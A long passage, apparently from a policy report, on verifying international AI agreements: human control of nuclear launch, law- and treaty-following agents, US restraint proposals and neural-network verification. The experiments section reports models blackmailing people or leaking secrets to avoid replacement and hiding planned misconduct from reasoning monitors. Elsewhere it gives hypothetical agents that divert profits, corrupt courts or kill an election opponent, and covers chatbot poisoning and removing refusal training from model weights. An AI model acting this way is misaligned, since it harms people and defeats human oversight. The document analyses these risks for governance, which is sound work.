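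Observing an exercise in which officers make every decision would do little to persuade a skeptic that China keeps humans in control. Suppose that American officials think this is 80% likely before the exercise. A compliant China would always produce such an exercise, and a China with a hidden automatic mode might do so nine times out of ten. Seeing the exercise would then raise the officials' confidence from 80% to only about 82%, because 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.82.

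Inspecting the software would be more direct, but inspectors could not measure it as they measured missiles at Votkinsk. A program that advises officers might differ from one that acts without them by a single setting, which operators could change after the inspectors left. Inspectors would have to establish that the code they read was running on every relevant machine, and that nothing else could send a launch order.

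Inspectors would also examine the system that each side most wants to hide. Anyone who learns how an enemy transmits launch orders has a better idea of how to block them. A thorough inspection could therefore increase the fear of a disarming attack, and with it the temptation to automate launch decisions.

### A human who only approves

Even if inspectors could confirm that a person gives every launch order, that person might have little control. A leader with a few minutes to decide might see a screen showing a reported attack, the system's confidence in that report and a recommended response. If the leader cannot examine the underlying data and has never known the system to be wrong, they may approve the recommendation almost automatically. In its 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly listed among its concerns shorter response times and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's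 output too readily.

This deference is especially dangerous when real attacks are very rare. A warning system might detect 99% of attacks and raise a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, false alarms will outnumber real ones by about 100 to 1. Officers will look for other evidence before believing an alarm if they understand this, but they may not if they know only that the system catches 99% of attacks.

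In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signaled that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly judged the alarm to be false, partly because he expected a real attack to involve more than five missiles. Petrov worked in early warning and controlled no weapons. The Lima statement does not cover early warning, so a government could replace someone in his position with software and still keep the promise.

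A more useful definition of human control would require that the person be able to reject the machine's advice and have independent information and enough time to use it. A government could test its own officers by planting false alarms in drills and counting how often they refused to act. If they approved every recommendation, their presence would add no protection. But a rival could use the results to learn how to fool those officers, so governments would be reluctant to share them.

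### Is an unverified promise worth anything?

Game theorists use the term cheap talk for messages that a sender can send without giving anything up. Such a message carries little information if the sender would want others to believe it whether or not it was true. The Lima statement fits this description. An accidental American launch could kill millions of Chinese people, so China benefits when American leaders keep control of American missiles, whether or not its own missiles are under human control. China would have reason to endorse the principle either way, and so would the United States.

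Neither side needed much confidence that the other would comply. If China secretly automated its launch decisions, Americans would be in more danger, but automating U.S. launch decisions too would probably not make them safer. Human control is therefore the better choice for each side at almost any level of trust. This helps explain why Biden and Xi could agree without inspectors, and why their agreement may have changed very little.

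The incentives would change if faster missiles or better attacks on command systems left leaders too little time to respond. A government that came to believe it needed automatic retaliation for deterrence might break the promise even if it was certain its rival was keeping it.

A public norm might be most useful if officials proposed automatic launch. They would have to explain why their country was abandoning a position its president had taken, and their opponents could cite the statement against them. The General Assembly already cited it a year after the Lima meeting, when urging other states to make similar declarations. MPR News' *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that China had never made such a statement before. China's earlier refusal to endorse the Seoul text suggests that it thought such a statement would have some consequences, although it may have objected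 to something else in that text.

At the same meeting, Biden complained about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs replied that there was no evidence of any, and that China opposes cyberattacks in all forms. That declaration is broader than the promise on nuclear weapons and equally unverified, but it was much less successful. It did not reassure American officials, because they believed that China was already carrying out such attacks and benefiting from them.

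## AI agents built to obey an agreement: law-following and treaty-following AI

The Lima statement relied on officials to keep their word. Some legal scholars want to build compliance into AI agents instead. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by acting on its own, such as by writing software, moving money or negotiating by email. Its owner would promise that the agent obeys a body of law or a single treaty, and could otherwise use it for any purpose.

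### Two firms that want to stop racing

Suppose X and Y, the two leading AI developers, want to stop racing each other. They consider a contract under which both adopt minimum safety measures and later split the profits from advanced AI, so that neither gains much by finishing first. Antitrust law might forbid this, but this example ignores that problem. Both firms would slow down now, but the winner would pay only later, when its agents might be far more capable than anyone the loser could hire to enforce the contract.

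X has reason to fear Y's agent, whose goal is to enrich Y's shareholders. The agent could create a second agent that secretly earns money and sends it directly to them. X's claim is against Y, and this money never passes through Y, so X would struggle to recover it even after discovering the scheme. Suppose Y's agents earn $100 billion, and X should get half. If $80 billion goes through the second agent, Y's books show only $20 billion, so X gets $10 billion and Y's shareholders get $90 billion. X could sue, but Y's agent might corrupt the court or make the case too expensive to pursue. The agent could do all this without orders from Y's managers. Y has the same worries about X, so the deal probably fails.

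Further promises might make the contract workable. Both firms agree that every sufficiently advanced agent they train, use or benefit from will follow the law. A neutral third party inspects the agents and their development, and is bound to secrecy so that neither firm learns the other's trade secrets. The firms also instruct their agents to treat the contract as binding on them, because contract law might otherwise bind only the firms. In a dispute, neither firm may use an AI system unless the other has free and equal access to it. If a term is ambiguous, the reading that restricts the agents more prevails.

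An agent that kept to these terms would not bribe the judge or hide the money. But the inspector has to predict how the agent will behave after deployment, when it may have opportunities it never had in testing. The inspector can ignore most of the agent's goals, but must establish that its respect for the law outweighs all its other goals.

### What a law-following agent refuses to do

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue in *Law-Following AI* (2025) that the law should require AI agents used in high-stakes settings, above all in government, to be law-following. A law-following agent would be loyal to its principal, the person or organization it works for, but would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. The proposal concerns future agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer.

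They contrast law-following AI with an "AI henchman," which obeys the law only when breaking it would hurt its principal. A henchman may look law-abiding most of the time, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. In one of their scenarios, set in 2032, an American president orders a team of military AI agents to kill an election opponent. Law-following agents would refuse, but these agents hack the opponent's self-driving campaign bus, steer it off a bridge and disguise the attack as the work of foreign hackers.

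Under the proposal, an agent would be a "legal actor," meaning that the law would attribute actions to it and impose duties on it, without necessarily giving it rights. Many offenses depend on intent, which is hard to attribute to software. For their scenarios, O'Keefe and colleagues assume that an agent breaks the law if a human would probably have broken it by doing the same thing, but they leave open what the permanent test should be.

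Participants at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025 raised two objections to this idea, according to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*. Some feared that putting duties on software would deflect attention from the company that built it. Others thought that duties without rights would be unworkable, since a fair ruling on whether an agent broke the law might require giving it a lawyer and an appeal. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues concede much of the second objection but reply that agents could still have far fewer rights than people. They leave the first unresolved, though they stress that victims could still sue an agent's principal. X would want to keep that option, because Y has assets to seize and its agent may have none.

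The set of laws the agent must obey is also undecided. O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the core of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, which covers wrongful injuries. They do not include contract law. An agent that obeyed only these priority laws would refuse to bribe a judge but might still divert the profits, unless the diversion was also fraud. X and Y therefore need the separate instruction to treat their contract as binding.

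The scenarios in *Law-Following AI* assume American law, but domestic law offers little reassurance to a foreign rival, so rival states would need a text that neither can rewrite alone. China's government can change Chinese law, and an American president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a government agent should be able to reject such an interpretation.

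### Putting a treaty inside the agent

*Treaty-Following AI* adapts the idea of law-following AI to relations between states. It proposes agents that carry out their government's orders unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. Part of its argument is that if an agent without this constraint attacked a foreign network, the victim could not easily tell whether an official had ordered the attack or the agent had chosen it as a useful step toward some other goal. Even an honest government would then struggle to prove its good faith. Human officials also sometimes refuse illegal orders or leak them to the press, and a loyal agent would be less likely to do either.

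In the simplest version, the agent reasons about the treaty in writing before it acts. Suppose two states have agreed that their agents will not "interfere with critical infrastructure," and an officer orders an agent to break into a foreign port's scheduling system to learn whether warships are due. The agent looks for clauses that the order might breach and finds this one. It considers whether a scheduling system is critical infrastructure and whether copying data is interference. If the text does not settle these questions, it consults related law or past rulings. Finally, it estimates how likely the action is to breach the treaty and compares that with the legal risk the treaty allows. If the estimate is 30% and the limit is 5%, the agent refuses, and may suggest buying satellite photographs instead.

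The treaty is a design limit on the agent, much like the published rules that AI companies already train their models to follow, but the agent is not a party to it. A sophisticated agent might exploit this by reasoning that treaties bind states, not software, so *Treaty-Following AI* recommends naming the covered agents in the treaty. It also argues that a state should answer for its agents' violations, since the state gives them their instructions and computing power. Lawyers disagree about whether international law already supports this, because the standard commentary on state responsibility requires some human act or omission.

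A government that still wanted to break into the port could retrain the agent, or give the job to another department or a private company whose agents the treaty did not cover. *Treaty-Following AI* focuses on agents deployed by states and leaves open whether a treaty should cover every agent in a country. Covering them all would make evasion harder, but governments would have to police every company and laboratory on their territory. In either case, the built-in refusal would prevent accidental breaches and make deliberate ones harder to pass off as accidents.

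### Who decides what the treaty means

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to give words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They must also consider how the parties have applied the treaty since signing it. Competent lawyers can follow these rules and still disagree. *Treaty-Following AI* distinguishes the best reading, which a neutral judge would reach, from a defensible one that a government's lawyer might argue for. It predicts that states will want agents that lean somewhat toward their own interests, and suggests that the parties might tolerate small differences.

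But the differences could be large. In the port example, one state's agents might decide that "interfere" means "disrupt," which would make copying data legal, while the other state's agents might decide that any intrusion counts as interference. Both sets of agents would be obeying the treaty as they read it, and each government would have grounds to accuse the other of cheating.

X and Y's rule that ambiguity should be resolved in favor of restriction would settle many such disputes. It would also make agents refuse more legitimate orders, and the harm from those refusals depends on the task. The workshop proceedings give the example of an autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to fire at a lawful target and so endangers the soldiers relying on it. Armed forces might accept the strict rule for attacks on power grids but would probably reject it on the battlefield.

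Another option is to give a tribunal the final say. It could rule on hypothetical cases before any agent faced them, and agents could extrapolate from its decisions. The tribunal would be extremely powerful, because a single ruling could change the behavior of every covered agent. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about domestic courts gaining similar power and suggest panels of randomly chosen judges. If a tribunal drifted too far from what the parties wanted, they might leave the treaty.

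A state could also try to influence the agents directly. How states later apply a treaty affects its meaning, so a government could flood the internet with false accounts of that practice. *Treaty-Following AI* cites the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories at least a third of the time. Treaty parties could reduce this danger by having their agents consult only an authenticated record, though they would have to agree on what to include.

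### Is obeying an agreement a narrow promise?

A promise to obey one treaty is narrow in that it leaves the agent's other goals unchanged. But the agent must apply the treaty correctly in every situation the treaty covers, including ones the negotiators never imagined.

A flat ban on a listed act is much easier to verify. Suppose the two states instead agree that their agents will never connect to 500 listed network addresses. Ordinary software outside the agent can block those addresses and record every attempt to reach them. An inspector only has to confirm that the software is in place and that the agent cannot bypass it. Nobody needs to know how the agent understands "interference."

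The flat ban also protects less, because the port may change its address or the agent may attack through a supplier that is not on the list. As under SALT I, a state could keep to the limit and still become more dangerous. A treaty-following agent that understood the purpose of the ban would refuse to go through the supplier, but the other side could rely on this only if it trusted the agent's judgment.

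Even agents with good judgment make many errors at scale. *Treaty-Following AI* envisions tens or hundreds of thousands of recorded decisions per agent each year. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 decisions a year, one in a thousand raises a real question about the treaty, and the agent answers 95% of those questions correctly. It would then make five mistakes a year, and a thousand such agents would make 5,000. Some would be needless refusals and others breaches. A rival that detected a breach could not easily tell whether it was an honest error.

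Negotiators could try to combine the two approaches. Agents can read much longer texts than a busy officer can, so a treaty could name individual military bases, undersea cables and data centers, and close likely loopholes in advance. Each addition would replace a matter of judgment with something closer to a listed act. But governments would have to agree on all of it, and a longer text is more likely to contradict itself.

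Some rules cannot be reduced to a list. For example, the laws of war forbid attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm relative to the expected military advantage, but the workshop proceedings cite the view that "military advantage" cannot be calculated in the abstract. Civilians who participate directly in hostilities become lawful targets, but the proceedings note that states often regard direct participation as largely undefinable. O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim to have solved this problem. They suggest that building the law into a system makes most sense where rules on its use cannot ensure compliance, as may happen when an agent acts with little supervision.

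Workshop participants also raised the problem of perfect enforcement. People dislike rigid enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits, and legislators often write rules on the assumption that officials will overlook minor violations. Software that applied every rule automatically could make obscure ones far more burdensome than anyone intended. According to the proceedings, agents probably should not obey every law perfectly. Such leniency works better in domestic law than between rival states, because a government that allowed its agents minor violations of a treaty would look as if it were cheating. The parties would have to write any tolerance into the treaty, as with the 5% limit on legal risk in the port example.

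It is also unclear whether an agent should follow a rule's wording or its purpose when the two conflict, and the workshop did not settle the question. An agent that follows the wording is easier to predict but also easier to manipulate through loopholes, while one that follows the purpose is harder to trick but has more freedom to decide what the negotiators intended.

### What experiments show

AI models have become much better at legal reasoning. On LegalBench, a set of legal tasks, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time in 2023 but recalled rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. The workshop proceedings report that GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher on the benchmark than GPT-3.5. They also warn that benchmark questions can leak into training data and may not represent real legal work.

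Open-ended tasks are a better guide to treaty interpretation. *Treaty-Following AI* describes an experiment in which researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law. The entries received average to superior scores. Judges praised their clarity and organization but found the legal analysis weaker, which is worrying because an agent would need that analysis to stay within a treaty.

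Models also seem to share some of people's intuitions about vague standards. When human jurors decide whether someone was negligent to skip a precaution, they give more weight to how common the precaution is than to whether it would have been worth the cost. A study in the proceedings found that language models did the same. This suggests that agents could apply a word like "reasonable" roughly as the public would, but two governments in a dispute may not want it applied that way.

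A model's explanation of its reasoning can be misleading, and an inspector who reads only the explanation might approve it. The legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models to identify rules of customary international law, which depend on what states do and what they believe they are obliged to do. The models described the correct method and gave plausible answers. But when Deeks and Hollis pressed the models on how they had reached those answers, they found that the models had searched the general literature, including reports by nonprofits, instead of applying the method.

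Most of these experiments test whether a model can work out what the law requires, but an agent may know the rule and break it anyway. *Treaty-Following AI* cites tests in which leading models, facing replacement or a change in their assigned goal, blackmailed people or leaked secrets, often despite direct instructions not to. In other experiments, researchers penalized models for planning misconduct in their written reasoning, and the models learned to leave the plans out. Training an agent to write impeccable legal reasoning might therefore only make its breaches harder to find.

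### How states would assure one another

*Treaty-Following AI* suggests that agents built to obey a treaty could reduce the need for intrusive inspections, because states would no longer have to monitor every order that officials give them. States would instead have to confirm that the other side's agents follow the treaty and continue to do so, which the article treats as an unsolved problem. It also describes today's agents as too unreliable for the scheme.

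The parties could begin by testing each other's agents on difficult cases until both accepted the answers, even if neither understood how the agents reached them. If an agent passed 3,000 independent tests without a mistake, the parties could be about 95% confident that its error rate was below one in a thousand. This estimate applies only to cases like those tested, and only if the agent does not behave better when it detects a test.

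Inspectors would then have to confirm that the agent in use was the approved one. They could check that nobody had altered its weights and require agents to connect regularly to a certified server, where an independent AI system would review a random sample of their legal judgments. A military or intelligence service might refuse, because even a small sample could reveal its plans. The sealed records and neutral data center that Harack and colleagues propose would protect those secrets better, but this approach suits agents poorly because agents constantly use outside tools.

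Developers also replace their models often, and each new version could interpret the treaty differently. The parties could freeze the approved model, leaving their governments with outdated agents, or repeat the tests for every release. Neither choice would reveal an unapproved agent in a secret data center. According to *Treaty-Following AI*, many states would probably have trouble hiding such a facility because of its power consumption and the attention of foreign spies.

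How soon a state noticed a breach would depend on what had been promised. A country that was supposed to receive a monthly share of AI profits would know within weeks if the payments stopped. A country whose power grid failed in a cyberattack might never prove that an AI agent was responsible, or whose it was. If the treaty banned using agents to automate AI research, a government could violate it entirely inside its own network, and its rivals might learn of it only when a much stronger model appeared.

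## A promise that AI will not be used to attack: the "Demonstrating Restraint" proposal

A treaty-following agent would have to interpret an entire agreement. A government could instead promise only that it will not use its AI to attack. Patell and Guest (2026) give this idea its fullest treatment so far in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not attack them even after building AI powerful enough to overwhelm them.

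"Demonstrating Restraint" uses "trampling" to mean using such AI to undermine another country's survival, and "restraint" to mean choosing not to. A restrained United States could still build the most powerful AI it can and use it for almost anything else.

### The fear of being trampled

Patell and Guest focus on AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. A country that had it well before others might use it to design new weapons, disable a rival's networks or skillfully manipulate foreign politics. Some writers expect this to give the country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning indefinite dominance across all forms of power. A rival that expected this might attack before the AI was ready, even at the risk of nuclear war, for the same reason that B attacks a rising A in the bargaining model.

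Nobody knows whether such an advantage is possible. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that governments can keep nuclear command systems off outside networks. Even a swarm of tiny drones sent to jam missile launchers would probably miss some, leaving perhaps dozens of warheads for retaliation. But a rival acts on what it believes, and it may overestimate both the technology and Washington's control over it. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as a sign of American state power, even though a company built it.

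Delaney lists attacks China might make if it were frightened enough, including cyberattacks on data centers, cable cutting by hired criminals, assassinations of researchers, and missile or nuclear strikes. He thinks there is a 70% chance that China would expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through such attacks. The chance of both is therefore 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. These figures are one researcher's guesses, and much of the 42% presumably comes from actions short of open war.

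Patell and Guest argue that restraint would benefit the United States, because a war with a country of similar strength would be extremely damaging even if America won. This is their answer to the concern that reassuring a rival is an undeserved concession. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for the best chance of winning.

### Promises that an aggressive government would also make

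Governments often make a promise believable by attaching a cost to it. Patell and Guest give two reasons this works badly here. The first, the power shift problem, is that a cost that matters today may be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The second, the type shift problem, is that a state's intentions can change. Elections replace leaders, and great power may change the leaders who stay, so a rival cannot safely infer from America's current behavior how it would behave if it were dominant.

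An example using invented numbers in Patell and Guest's model shows how signals fail. War now would give each side a payoff of -20, and peace would give everyone 0. Trampling would give the rival -100, an aggressive American government 100, and a restrained one 0. The rival cannot tell which kind of government it faces and will attack unless it sees a convincing signal.

Suppose the United States gives up 15 as a gesture of good faith. This is a sunk cost, which it cannot recover whatever it does later.

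| American government | Pays 15 and avoids war | Pays nothing and faces war |
|---|---|---|
| Restrained | −15 | −20 |
| Aggressive | 100 − 15 = 85 | −20 |

Both kinds of government pay, so the rival learns nothing. Raising the price does not help, because a restrained government would pay at most 20 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 120 because it would also be buying the chance to dominate. Any price too high for the aggressive government would also be too high for the restrained one, which would go to war instead. Costs that come later regardless of behavior, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, have the same problem.

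By contrast, if trampling triggered a penalty of 110 for breaking the promise, an aggressive government would end up with 100 − 110 = −10 and would do better to keep the peace. The rival still would not know which government it faced, but it would not need to. The power shift problem returns if AI raises the value of dominance from 100 to 1,000, because breaking the promise would then be worth 890 even after the penalty.

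Penalties that large are hard to find. The usual one is a damaged reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Penalties for breaking treaties come mainly from other countries, according to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, but a dominant America might no longer need their trade or goodwill.

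To see the effect of a type shift, suppose the rival is sure that the present American government is restrained but worries about the next one. The rival loses 20 if it attacks now and an average of 100*p* if it waits, where *p* is the probability that a later government dominates it. Waiting is at least as good only if *p* is no more than 20%, so the rival must be at least 80% confident that a later government won't dominate it. Patell and Guest claim in their appendix that this worry can also undo a promise backed by a penalty. But in their model, a penalty above 100 would restrain an aggressive successor too, unless the successor valued dominance even more. Changes of leadership are a bigger problem when the rival's confidence depends on the character of the current leaders.

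### AI that cannot attack, or refuses to

Patell and Guest therefore consider foreclosure guarantees, which would remove the option of trampling altogether. The United States might guarantee that its AI lacks dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons that would disarm a rival. These capabilities may emerge as AI becomes more generally competent, so developers would have to suppress them deliberately. Alternatively, the United States could make a guarantee about propensities, namely that the AI would refuse to use these capabilities even if its operator asked.

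A rival certain of either guarantee would have no reason to fear trampling and could ignore the AI's other goals. But developers do not know how to make an AI refuse reliably. Users have often made models do things that the developers tried to prevent, and here the user might be an army with strong reasons to keep trying.

Verifying the guarantee may be even harder. Anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. As with treaty-following agents, a rival would therefore have to check that the copy in use was the one it had tested. It would also have to rule out undeclared systems, which could do what the declared ones refused to do. Patell and Guest suggest that this could require tracking large amounts of computing power, similar to Baker's chip accounting.

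Inventions with both civilian and military uses create another gap. An AI that refuses to design weapons might still invent a lighter material, which human engineers then use in a better missile. Closing this gap would mean barring the AI from any research with military applications, and so from much of the science that makes it valuable.

The guarantee must also hold when AI helps to build its own replacement. Patell and Guest consider a rule that each system may help to create a successor only if the successor carries the same guarantee. But if each generation had a 95% chance of preserving the guarantee, the chance that it lasted ten generations would be only about 60%.

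Success would also create risks. Developers want to be able to correct an AI's goals if they turn out to be wrong, and this rule would deliberately make one goal resistant to correction. Someone could also use the same technique to lock in a malicious principle.

### Sovereignty clauses

A more modest version requires no new technology. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the rules that AI companies train their models to follow. The United States has already promised such respect in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué with China. Delaney suggests a clause that would forbid an AI from helping the United States overthrow foreign governments and require the AI to block any attempt to create an AI without the same safeguard. He thinks the US government may be unwilling to accept so strong a constraint.

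Patell and Guest think such a clause would have some value even if officials could get around it, because it would still signal American intentions. The government could strengthen the clause by auditing any removal of it, limiting access to models without it, and changing the specification through a public process. Officials who wanted to misuse the AI would then have to take extra steps that others might notice.

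Anthropic has already published something similar. In a passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the constitution for its Claude models tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. A Chinese official might find this only mildly reassuring, since a model could treat a war that Congress had authorized as legitimate. *Claude's Constitution* also warns that Claude's behavior might not always reflect the document's ideals.

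The Pentagon has already fought Anthropic over narrower limits. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes," while Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Fortune (2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. A Pentagon official insists the designation still stands despite a court ruling, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

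Neither of Anthropic's limits would stop the military from using Claude to plan an attack on another country, as long as people controlled the weapons. If the Pentagon resists limits this narrow, it would probably resist a sovereignty clause much more strongly.

### Collateral, locked weapons and automatic penalties

In their more speculative proposals, Patell and Guest try to create larger penalties than damage to reputation can impose, or to build restraint into the weapons. They acknowledge that the United States is very unlikely to accept any of these proposals today.

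One proposal is escrow, in which the United States would give assets to a third party and forfeit them if it broke its promise. Returning the assets on a fixed date would not work, because an aggressive government could collect them and attack the next day. AI chips might avoid this problem, because the United States could keep many of them in a country it has little control over and use them remotely for as long as it kept its promise. If it attacked, the host could seize or destroy them. The United States might try to take them back by force, but it would have to strike the host and its main target at the same time.

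The size of the deposit is a harder problem. It would have to be small enough that Congress would part with it now, but large enough to matter to a much richer country later. Patell and Guest raise the possibility of depositing prized historical artifacts, which AI could not make more abundant.

The United States could also build weapons with a lock that lets them fire only in response to an attack, an idea that Patell and Guest take from Eric Drexler's writing on nanotechnology. A rival would need to know that nobody could remove the lock and that the United States did not also have too many ordinary weapons. The weapons would also have to identify attacks correctly, even though their owner might fake an attack to unlock them and an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked.

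A geographical limit is simpler, because a missile that shuts down over a certain country only has to determine its location. But if the limit were permanent, the missile could not be used to retaliate against that country, and so would not deter that country from attacking.

With automatic degradation, an American first strike would trigger damage to America's own assets, such as a power cut at important military data centers. Patell and Guest cite the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a partial precedent. If a participant reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic penalty gives a rival a reason to fake evidence of an American attack, so Washington would want a way to cancel the penalty. But an aggressive government could use the same override to escape the penalty after a real attack.

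### What counts as an attack?

All of these schemes need a definition of the forbidden act. Patell and Guest define a first strike as a preemptive attack designed to prevent or severely limit retaliation, with or without nuclear weapons. A ban on first strikes would miss many hostile acts that a ban on trampling or a sovereignty clause might cover. Neither of those has precise limits, but a plausible reading would be:

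| Act | No first strike | No trampling | Respect for sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling a rival's nuclear forces by surprise | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Secretly bringing down a government | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Sabotaging one power station | Allowed | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
| Stealing military secrets | Allowed | Allowed | Disputed |
| Cutting off vital imports | Allowed | Depends on the damage | Disputed |
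| Outgrowing a rival's economy | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

A wider promise protects more but is harder to believe. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) observe in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that intelligence and cyber agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology. A promise to stop all of this would probably be false from the start. It would also ban some of the spying that governments rely on to catch cheating. A promise that bans sabotage but allows espionage is difficult too, because hackers who break into a power grid to study it may later be able to shut it down.

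Influence operations are especially hard to police. American law defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. The president must normally notify the congressional intelligence committees before such an operation begins, but can limit the notice to eight senior members of Congress or delay it. If AI helped run a campaign that brought down a foreign government, the victims and most of Congress might never learn who was responsible. Patell and Guest suggest tightening the exceptions to the notice requirement.

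Even open attacks can escape a carelessly written law. A 2014 bill that never became law would have required the president to consult Congress before a "significant armed conflict," defined as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An AI-run strike might involve no soldiers and be over in an afternoon. American administrations have also argued that the 2011 air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities" and that the 2018 strikes in Syria were not war in the constitutional sense. A rival could reasonably expect similar arguments about an AI attack.

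Economic growth is a different kind of threat. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States might prefer to outgrow and out-innovate its rivals instead of ruling them by force. But Delaney counts China as nearly disempowered if it stops being a great power, even if the Communist Party stays in office. A promise of restraint would not address the fear of losing that status through economic competition, even if the United States kept its promise.

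### Why partial assurance may be enough

A promise with all these gaps could still prevent a war if the rival is already unsure how much danger it faces. Patell and Guest point out that the rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one against others.

Suppose, again for illustration, that the rival puts these three chances at 60%, 70% and 60%, each assuming the one before. Its overall risk is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 25%, which is above the 20% at which it would attack in the earlier example. If sovereignty clauses and steady diplomacy cut the last figure to 45%, the risk would fall to about 19%, and the rival would wait. But a rival certain of the first two points would still see a 45% risk and would attack.

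The assurance may also need to last only a few years if the rival expects to catch up. Regular talks during that period could give the rival fresh evidence of American intentions, although it would have little reason to believe words alone. The United States would also have to avoid alarming the rival by accident. For example, Patell and Guest suggest tighter oversight of secret weapons developed with AI, but announcing this oversight could make other governments think that such weapons were close.

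### Restraint, resilience or sabotage

Other American proposals use "restraint" differently. *AI and Grand Strategy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends fewer military commitments abroad and more attention to the economy. It does not propose a promise about how the United States would use AI, and it denies that China's pursuit of AI dominance is an existential threat. If Chinese leaders took the same view of American AI, they would have little fear for Patell and Guest's measures to reduce.

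In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organization RAND, Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programs. This promise would restrain the country that fears falling behind, whereas Patell and Guest want to restrain the one that pulls ahead. Mazarr also wants the United States to show restraint in using new AI capabilities, but he thinks the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. His plan relies mainly on resilience, which includes better cybersecurity, dispersed AI facilities and the ability to retaliate after an attack.

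*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favors resilience and adds ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons. Such defenses depend less on a rival's honesty, but they would do little to reassure a weaker country that could not afford them.

Hendrycks and Khoja believe that no country could trust a rival with sole control of superintelligence. They write that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. They defend Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a strategy named in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), in which states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage rivals' projects. In their view, pursuing such dominance may itself be an act of war and sabotage may be self-defense, so the two sides could not agree on who had attacked first.

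Mazarr replies that neither the United States nor China could destroy hundreds of AI sites on the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that neither would know when to strike. Hendrycks and Khoja think large data centers are vulnerable enough, and propose treating fully automated AI research as a warning line. They also expect threats of sabotage to push states toward inspections, because a state that can punish cheating has more reason to sign an agreement.

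Patell and Guest would agree that Russia should not rely on assurances alone, but they object that the case against trust ignores what a state could do to earn it, such as accepting penalties or technical limits. They concede that these measures would probably not fully reassure a rival convinced that America would gain a decisive advantage and want to use it. Delaney, too, finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could do before gaining such an advantage that would bind it afterwards. The value of these measures therefore depends heavily on how suddenly the rival expects America to gain that advantage. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, which would leave room for partial assurances, while Hendrycks and Khoja fear that automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one.

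## Proving a property of a neural network: the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance system

Patell and Guest's foreclosure guarantees would require strong evidence that an AI system will never do a certain thing. The strongest evidence would be a mathematical proof, and researchers can already prove some statements about small neural networks. The best-known example involves ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone how to avoid other aircraft.

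### What the networks compute

The designers of ACAS Xu originally stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which was a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As an experiment, they replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove that these prototype networks behaved as intended.

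Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction from the drone to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict," meaning the drone can stay on course, and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. There are 45 networks because the designers trained one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values).

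The network has 300 hidden units in six layers between its inputs and outputs. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and adds a constant to get *z*. It then outputs max(0, *z*), which replaces negative values with zero. A unit is "on" if *z* is positive and "off" if *z* is negative.

### The form of the guarantee

Formal guarantees about networks usually have this form:

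For every input *x* in region *X*, the output *N*(*x*) lies in region *Y*.

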